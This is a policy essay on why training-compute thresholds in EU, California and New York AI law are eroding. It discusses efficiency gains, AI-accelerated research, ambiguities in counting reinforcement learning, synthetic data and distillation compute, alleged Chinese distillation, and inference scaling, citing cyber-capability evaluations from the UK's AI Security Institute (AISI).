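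### Followers catch up while leaders move ahead

Cheaper training helps everybody, including the companies that already spend the most. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects in a working paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, which Heim and Pilz summarise in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time, so the best-funded developers can go further than before.

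Image recognition is a simple example of the access effect. Training a model to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 by 2021. Better chips and better algorithms both contributed to the drop. Better algorithms alone halved the compute needed about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

The performance effect explains why this does not necessarily let small companies overtake large ones. Suppose a leading company reaches a dangerous capability today with 10^26 operations, and the compute in its training runs grows fourfold a year. A smaller company can afford only 2 × 10^25 operations. If g is 6, the smaller company can reach the same capability in about 11 months. By then the leader is using about 3.5 × 10^26 operations and its methods are five times as efficient, so its newest model has about 17 times the effective compute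 of its model today. The leader's advantage in effective compute over the smaller company has therefore grown from five times to about 17 times.

In this example, a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations still covers the leader but not the smaller company, which now has the capability that brought the leader under the law a year earlier. Other companies with similar budgets can do the same. If officials chose 10^26 because models at that level seemed dangerous enough to need attention, the threshold now misses models it was meant to cover, even though frontier training is more expensive than ever.

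If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, then in two years a developer using just under 10^26 operations could build an uncovered model that would take about 3.6 × 10^27 operations with today's methods. If it improves threefold a year, the figure is 9 × 10^26.

Heim and Pilz still think governments should focus oversight on the largest spenders, because dangerous capabilities will usually appear there first. Officials could then prepare before others catch up. For instance, they suggest that companies could use a leading model to find and fix software vulnerabilities before anyone can exploit them with a weaker model. This works less well where attack is easier than defence, which they fear may be the case in biotechnology. It also depends on how long others take to catch up. If g is 3, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget needs about two years, and if g is 20, about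 nine months.

For simplicity, their model assumes that all developers get the same efficiency improvements and that each one's budget stays constant. In practice, leaders have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, both of which extend their lead. Publishing an AI model's parameters shortens that lead, because anyone can then use the capability without paying to train it.

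### Does algorithmic research need a lot of compute?

If researchers needed enormous amounts of compute to find better methods, limits on compute would slow the decline in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Barnett tested this by listing 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the combined speed of the chips that ran them.

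Testing most of the innovations took very little computation by the standards of frontier training. The experiments behind the transformer, on which nearly all current language models are based, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. The American threshold is 2.5 million times higher. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation to test, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these, such as ZeRO, a method for splitting a model across many chips, needed a lot of hardware for a short time.

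Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would capping hardware at eight H100 chips, about one server. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries either.

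However, among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, that number rose about 2.5-fold a year, while the speed of the hardware used roughly doubled. If these trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 operations and 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might begin to matter.

The study probably understates how much compute researchers use. Published papers seldom include failed experiments, and the first paper on a method often doesn't show that it works at scale, which others do later. Barnett also had no access to the internal research of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and left out post-training. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully, so the experiments might have been possible with less.

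Other researchers think the dependence on compute is much stronger. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team found that the most valuable past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues argue that an improvement that helps only in large models may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers without much compute could easily discard it. They think limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecasts that companies that invest less in compute also make slower progress on algorithms.

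These findings can be reconciled. Barnett shows that researchers can often invent a method with little compute, while the other findings mostly concern learning which methods work at scale and then benefiting from them, which probably does require a large stock of chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that efforts to limit algorithmic progress are likely to fail unless they also limit compute.

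The compute thresholds now in law don't limit either one, since they only trigger duties and apply to each model separately. A company could run thousands of experiments of 10^23 operations each, use the results to train a much better model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and stay below the American threshold throughout. The thresholds will therefore do little to slow algorithmic progress, even if it depends on compute, and that progress is making them obsolete.

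### AI is speeding up the research

All the estimates so far cover periods when people did most of the work of improving AI models. Progress sped up once even then. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. The change came around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Recent evidence suggests that progress has accelerated again, this time partly because of AI itself. Between August and October 2026, staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March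 2024 to October 2025. Progress was already fast in that earlier period, most of which came after the 2024 acceleration.

The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, which might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

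METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Its rough guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The evidence mostly covers tasks with clear right answers, so it is less certain that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at messier work.

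METR measured how quickly capability is rising, not how quickly the compute needed for a fixed capability is falling, so its result doesn't directly give a value of g. If efficiency gains accelerated similarly, with developers making two years' worth in one, the yearly factor would be squared. A threefold rate would become ninefold, and a sixfold rate 36-fold. At 36-fold, the compute needed for a given capability would fall from the American threshold to the European one in less than eight months.

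Anthropic's safety policy treats this kind of acceleration as a warning sign once capabilities progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reads the assessment's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress.

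Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the causes, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. If the company can keep its best methods secret, competitors will take longer to catch up than in Heim and Pilz's model, where everyone gets the same improvements. Regulators will also find it harder to judge Anthropic's models by their training compute, because the same compute could produce a much more capable model there than at a company that relies on published methods.

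## What does a count of training compute leave out?

Better algorithms make a compute threshold outdated, but lawmakers could in principle update it. Epoch AI argues, in a 2025 essay written jointly with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, that newer training methods cause a problem that a new threshold probably won't solve. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute, so a regulator could leave out the rest and get nearly the same total. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, generating training data and training one model to imitate another, so the total depends much more on which of these a regulator counts.

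The essay describes three problems with compute-based rules. An operation in one stage of training can add far more capability than an operation in another. Some of the compute that improves a model goes into other models that help train it. And a finished model can do more when it has tools and time to reason, as the next section discusses.

### What regulators add up

The most detailed counting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a developer should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers the subject in one sentence, which counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement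 learning or "other material modifications".

| Computation | European Commission | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted if the data is not public, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Training a model that the new model learns to imitate | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model to grade answers | Not counted | Not mentioned |
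| Training the existing model that a developer builds on | Counted | Counted, but unclear if another company trained it |
| Safety tests and exploratory research | Not counted | Not mentioned |

New York adopted California's definition almost word for word in March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A developer could reasonably count or leave out any kind of computation that these laws don't mention.

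*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check the totals that developers report. An inspector with access to a developer's records would still need to know which computation to include in the total.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is the same kind of computation as answering a customer's question. The Commission's general rule appears to include it, because the model can't learn without the attempts. SB 53 names reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether to count the attempts or only the parameter adjustments.

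The grader is often another AI model, called a reward model. Training one can require millions of sample answers, and the reward model's quality largely determines what the main model learns. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers don't have to count the compute used to train reward models toward the European total.

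Reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability for relatively little compute. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built from. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. However, some of the improvement came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering.

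DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better example because the scores come from the same model before and after reinforcement learning. That training raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, but a regulator who looked only at training compute would have seen an increase of about 20% over pretraining.

At the time of Epoch AI's analysis, the reinforcement learning compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Reinforcement learning compute can't keep growing that fast, because it would soon require more chips than developers have. But even a short period of such growth would make it a large part of total training compute. A disagreement about how to count it would once have changed the total by about 1%, but could now change it by much more.

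### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has written or modified. Developers produce it by running an existing model, which may belong to another company. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, and this took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's entire pretraining. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case.

The Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer throws away. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the generating model is as large as the one being trained, and the developer keeps one token in ten, producing each kept token takes about 20 operations per parameter. Counting generation as well as training therefore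 raises the total for each kept token from about 6 operations per parameter to about 26.

Developers don't have to count the computation behind synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because they may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. The computation behind private synthetic data can also be hard to count. A developer that buys answers from another company's model knows how many tokens it received, but often not how many parameters the model has, so it can only guess how many operations were used to generate them.

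US Executive Order 14110 did not count the compute used to generate synthetic data, and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute also leave it out. The European Commission counts it, so Epoch's forecasts of how many models will exceed the European threshold may be too low.

The essay questions whether even a complete count would solve the problem, because researchers poorly understand how much each use of compute adds to capability. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot used AI models to build practice environments for its Kimi K2 model, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. The number of operations used to build an environment is a poor guide to how much a model learns from it.

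### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Sometimes it trains on the teacher's written answers, as with other synthetic data. If the developer has full access to the teacher, the student can also learn from the probability the teacher gives every possible next token, which contains much more information. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Developers now use distillation routinely because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for instance, trained the smaller Llama 4 models with help from a much larger one called Behemoth.

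Suppose a company trains a teacher with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, this takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It then trains a student with 20 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^24. The teacher also processes each of the student's tokens to provide the probabilities, which takes two operations per parameter for each token and adds 1.6 × 10^25 in total.

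| What the student's total includes | Operations | Above the European threshold (10^25)? | Above the American threshold (10^26)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 2.4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| The same, plus running the teacher for the student | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| The same, plus the teacher's own training | 1.4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The Commission accepts a 30% error in a developer's estimate, but here the largest total is almost 60 times the smallest. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count. The guidelines don't directly address the compute used to run the teacher, but it probably counts because it contributes to the student's capabilities.

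Leaving out the teacher's training makes the student look less capable than it is. Including all of it would also be misleading, because the student would then have a higher total than its teacher despite probably being the weaker model. If the company distilled five students, the same 1.2 × 10^26 operations would appear in all five totals. Regulators have disagreed about which error is worse. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting the teacher's compute and notes that the Commission's draft guidelines counted it too. The final version, from July 2025, left it out.

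The European rules might cover the student in another way. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as a single model, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model begins and ends. If a company's teacher model is covered, a student the company trains from it might be covered too. However, a student that learns from 20 trillion tokens arguably has its own large pretraining run, which would make it a new model.

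The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate rule for distillation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), the rule covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. At the chip prices that Heim and Koessler used in 2024, training the student would cost about $1.7 million, or about $13 million including the cost of running the teacher. Whether the rule covered the student would therefore have depended on whether the teacher's compute counted. The legislature removed the clause in March 2026, before the law took effect.

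### Building on an existing model

A developer can also train a finished model further, in which case most of the computation has already happened, perhaps years earlier and at another company. The Commission adds any further training by the original company to the model's total. A different company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the original model is above the European threshold and the second company can't find out or estimate its compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations.

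The Commission expects a change that uses more than a third of a model's original training compute to alter the model's risks in ways the original provider couldn't foresee. But R1-Zero's large improvement in mathematics took only about a fifth of the compute of its pretraining, so a second company doing that training would have been below the limit. The Commission could still decide that the second company is a provider, because the one-third rule is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

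California's SB 53 is harder to apply when one company modifies another's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and publishes its parameters, and another fine-tunes it with 10^24. The total is above the 10^26 threshold, so the modified model seems to be a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the second company used only 10^24 operations. It may therefore have no duty to publish a report on the modified model, and the first company had no part in the modification. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the New York law, which has almost the same definition, applies to them.

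An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model. Fine-tuning matters more now because companies often build on each other's models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers are building products on open Chinese models.

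### The dispute over Chinese distillation

Distillation can also transfer capability from one country to another without the compute that produced it. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), they alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

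American developers had made similar accusations earlier in the year. Just Security reports that in February, Anthropic accused three of the six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using over 24,000 fake accounts to collect Claude's answers in more than 16 million exchanges. If these accusations are accurate, the Chinese models gained some of their ability from training runs in American data centres, whose compute is not counted in the Chinese companies' totals.

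Sources agree much less about how much of China's progress distillation explains. The three agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, in a passage CyberScoop quoted. Yusuf Mahmood told a congressional committee in April that it lets Chinese companies build near-frontier models without costly innovation. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) also reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July.

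The published figures fit the more moderate view better. A training run at the European threshold might use 14 trillion tokens, and 10 billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. So little data could not have replaced pretraining, so the Chinese companies must still have needed a lot of compute of their own. The data could have helped them much more in post-training, where a small amount of good material can make a big difference. But the number of tokens a company took doesn't show how much its models improved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the data.

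The answer matters for American policy. If distillation is the main cause, it could undercut the controls on chip exports, as Reuters points out, and American companies could slow their Chinese competitors by protecting their models better. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as methods of detecting and blocking large-scale distillation improve. If Chinese developers owe their progress mostly to better algorithms of their own, blocking distillation would slow them much less.

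## How much capability can extra computation at run time add?

A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but the model can solve harder problems, with no change to its parameters, if the user runs it with more computation on each one. Compute thresholds don't count this inference compute, and how much that matters depends on how far it can substitute for training.

### How a fixed model gets better answers

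The simplest method is to let the model write more before it answers. Ten times as much reasoning takes roughly ten times the computation. In the extra text, the model can split a problem into steps, notice a mistake and start again. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, tried to measure how much this adds. He compared only one pair of models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model from Anthropic, and the model it was probably built from. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Sonnet 3.7 scored 34 percentage points higher. When the two models wrote the same amount, it scored only 6 points higher, and the other 28 points came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. On two other benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain.

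Another method is to make many attempts and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a more than 99% chance in 500. But the user has to recognise the right answer. That is easy for a program that must pass a test, or an attack that either breaks into a computer or fails. For an essay or a medical opinion, the user has to take a vote among the answers or have another model judge them, and much of the benefit can disappear.

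Agents combine both methods. An agent runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes for hours. When the record of its work gets too long, software replaces the older parts with a summary. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster. Every submission received a numerical score. All four agents kept improving up to the largest budgets.

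Liu and colleagues compared this with starting over many times. Suppose a model makes eleven independent attempts, split into a group of ten and a group of one. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the larger group wins ten times out of eleven. On the Elo scale, which chess uses to convert odds of winning into ratings, that is a lead of 400 points. Making ten times as many independent attempts therefore always adds 400 points. Several of the four agents gained faster than this at first, but by the largest budgets all four were gaining more slowly, and starting over would have been a better use of the tokens. On one puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat both one long session and ten short ones. The best human contestants in a programming competition, by contrast, kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

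### Ord's argument

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by Ord, argues that the consequences for governments depend on whether developers use the extra inference compute to answer users or to help train the next model.

For the first case, Ord offers a rule of thumb for how capable a model becomes:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

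A model trained with 10^24 operations is well below both the European and the American threshold. If a user gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the rule adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude to its effective training compute. It then performs about as well as a model trained with 10^27 operations, which is above both thresholds. A user with only a few important problems could use an even larger multiple.

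Inference is also harder for outsiders to detect than training. Training works best with the chips close together, but separate answers can come from separate sites, so a government that watches only the largest data centres would miss more inference than training. But if every answer takes 100 times the compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so use of a newly capable model spreads more slowly. Anyone who steals the model also still has to pay for the computation.

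In the second case, a developer uses a model's slow, expensive answers to train a successor that gives equally good answers quickly. The developer then lets the successor reason at length, which produces still better answers, and trains another successor on those. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure consulted the network thousands of times to look ahead, which made the combination stronger than the network alone. After every 25,000 games against itself, the program trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen. It played 29 million games in 40 days. The final version had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, which is about the level of a human professional. The AlphaGo version that beat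 the champion Lee Sedol was rated 3,739.

Ord's original essay described inference as "breaking" compute thresholds, but a later report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025), says only that inference complicates them. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from longer reasoning, and Ord expects the most capable models to still be among those trained with a lot of compute.

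### The price of replacing training

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested the first case with public benchmark results. The work came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Such a ban would be undermined if people could make up for smaller training runs with extra computation at run time.

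Ruiloba Portilla grouped results on four benchmarks by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each group. In every half-year period, scores rose with more tokens, then flattened or fell. The level at which they flattened rose over time. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget.

The analysis concludes that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, but the example behind this figure gives about 1.2. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million, or 14.4 times as many.

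Both figures fit the 2023 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, which Ruiloba Portilla cites for comparison. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their results for each technique. Villalobos and Atkinson expected most techniques to save about one order of magnitude of training compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of inference compute. Making many attempts could replace up to three orders of magnitude of training compute when answers are easy to check, but only one when they are hard to check.

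| Estimate | Orders of inference per order of training saved | Extra inference needed to replace 1,000 times the training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's rule of thumb | 1.4 | About 19,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, stated rate | 1.4 | About 16,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA example | 1.2 | About 3,000 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, many attempts with cheap checking | 2 | 1,000,000 times |
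| Villalobos and Atkinson, many attempts with expensive checking | 1.45 | Not possible, since the saving stops at 10 times |

If anything, the corrected rate makes Ord's example easier to achieve, and counting operations instead of tokens makes it easier still. A model with a tenth of the training compute is usually smaller, and if its developer reduced parameters and data equally, each token takes about a third as many operations. The GPQA example then takes only about 4.5 times as many operations. So Ruiloba Portilla's case against Ord depends on the plateaus. If scores stop rising after developers have saved one order of magnitude of training compute, they can't save three, whatever the rate.

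The evidence for plateaus is weaker than it looks. Each point on the charts is a different model or setting, so the charts don't show what happens when one model gets more and more tokens. The token budgets were also small. The counts are totals for a whole benchmark, so 1.6 million tokens on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is about 8,000 per question. Ruiloba Portilla also left out repeated attempts, where Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings.

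Models with more training compute also tend to be newer, so some of their lead may come from better methods. A fairer comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one took about nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every reasoning setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test of customer service agents. Extra inference seems to replace training best on problems that the smaller model can nearly solve already, which is somewhat reassuring if the dangerous tasks are the hard ones.

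### What a token limit hides

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run tests with much larger budgets, including The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau, and that the operator needed no particular technical skill to get this gain. The best run completed 22 steps. Newer models have finished the attack, but AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that none did so with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI now estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack, up from 14 in the earlier study.

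An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have concluded that no model could carry out the attack. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take. The fitted exponent is between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs roughly 60% to 100% more tokens. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a similar exponent, 0.64, for GPT-5.4 on mathematical puzzles. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the evaluator records a failure when the agent only ran out of tokens.

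The token limit also affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long they take a human, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year is also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because in May 2026 AISI put the longest task in the set at 12 hours.

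A single run with a budget of this size is cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. Large budgets are expensive for evaluators, who must repeat many tasks several times, but an attacker may need only one success.

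Extra computation helps less evenly in other subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) raised the budgets on five public benchmarks above their usual levels and averaged the gains across six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
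| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks already had large budgets, and McFadyen and colleagues did not double them. HealthBench is a clearer case of a plateau, since using over 600 times as many tokens brought almost no improvement. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

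The scoring was also generous. On most of the benchmarks, a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, and in half the runs the model learned after each submission whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without. A person asking a question that nobody can answer yet would gain less. A hacker gets the feedback automatically, because a break-in either works or fails. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar difference within cybersecurity. More spending helped agents solve hacking challenges but did not meaningfully help them investigate attacks as defenders.

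These results do not show that enough tokens can turn a weak model into a strong one. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt points out that a 20-hour job takes a model more tokens than a 20-minute one, just as it takes a person more time. He would reserve "inference scaling" for cases where a model uses more compute relative to the cost of a human doing the same task. On that view, The Last Ones may simply require 30 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model McFadyen and colleagues tested on it, stopped improving well before the limit of 100 million tokens, while most of the newer models kept improving.

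AISI and Ruiloba Portilla therefore agree that better models make better use of extra tokens. This counts against Ord's example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27. The finding is of limited help to a regulator, though, because AISI compared newer models with older ones, and the newer models' advantage may come from better methods rather than more training compute. The Claude models that advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 training operations can also be given 50 million tokens.

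### Models that train their successors

The second possibility in Ord's argument is harder to test because it would occur inside companies. Ruiloba Portilla found two conditions that would make it attractive.

Developers are training smaller models on more data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind worked out which balance of parameters and data gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, a result known as Chinchilla. Relative to that balance, model size has halved about every 15 months. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data (C ≈ 6ND), so a developer who halves the parameters and doubles the data uses the same training compute, and a regulator would see no difference in the total. But each token the finished model produces takes half as much computation. Models can shrink only so far, and one estimate puts the smallest useful size at about 30% of the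 Chinchilla optimum.

The other condition is that inference is getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index falls about 73-fold a year, taking the median across several scores. A weighted average gives 32,000-fold, or 27-fold if it excludes one score level distorted by the very expensive o1. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall at only 5- to 10-fold a year. Its main example is a score of about 27% on FrontierMath, which took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. Because the price per token rose, the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

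Both trends would make the loop cheaper, but they have a more ordinary explanation. A company with hundreds of millions of users wants small, cheap models whether or not it uses them to train successors. The price figures also describe capabilities that developers have already reached, whereas the loop needs the best answers available, which are expensive.

Published experiments on small models show gains that soon shrink or stop. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model that learned from itself went from 21% to 66% on competition mathematics in 30 training steps, then slipped to 65% by step 50. Its answers also became more than four times as long, so part of the gain may come from longer reasoning, which the self-training is supposed to make unnecessary. *ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model to rewrite mathematical proofs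 and got most of its gains in the first two or three rounds. In *Better, Faster* (2026), two standard methods improved a small model's medical exam results at first and then made them worse. A new method kept improving the results over five rounds, but by less each time.

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) suggests a reason. Its models learned from their own correct answers to small text-editing puzzles. They did better than the original model when given few attempts, but worse when given many. Training had made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, without adding new ones. None of these experiments comes close to the scale of AlphaGo Zero, which had a perfect referee and over a thousand rounds, so they are weak evidence about what a leading company could do.

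In October 2025, Ord wrote that the lack of any visible success with language models should give people pause. Companies use synthetic data on a large scale, but outsiders can't tell how many rounds they run, how much each round adds, or whether the gains shrink as they did in the small experiments. If the loop does work, its computation may count toward a legal threshold, since it is part of training. Officials might still learn of the result late. Ord reads the AI Act as requiring oversight only once a developer places a model on the European market, though other scholars think it covers most internal use too.

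### Proposals to regulate inference

In his report, Ord considers adding a second, lower threshold. The law would cover every model above 10^26 operations of pretraining, and also models above about 10^24 if their developers had trained them to benefit from long reasoning. This rule would be simple to write, but most leading models now reason at length, so in practice it might lower the threshold a hundredfold. Ord himself objects that a second threshold would blur the clear line that makes thresholds useful.

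Other proposals keep the threshold but change what happens after a model crosses it. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, calls for capability tests that take the inference budget into account, and for logs of models' reasoning in regulated uses. Such tests are feasible now, since AISI already tests at several budgets, and Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to consider inference compute. Logs are less dependable, because the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

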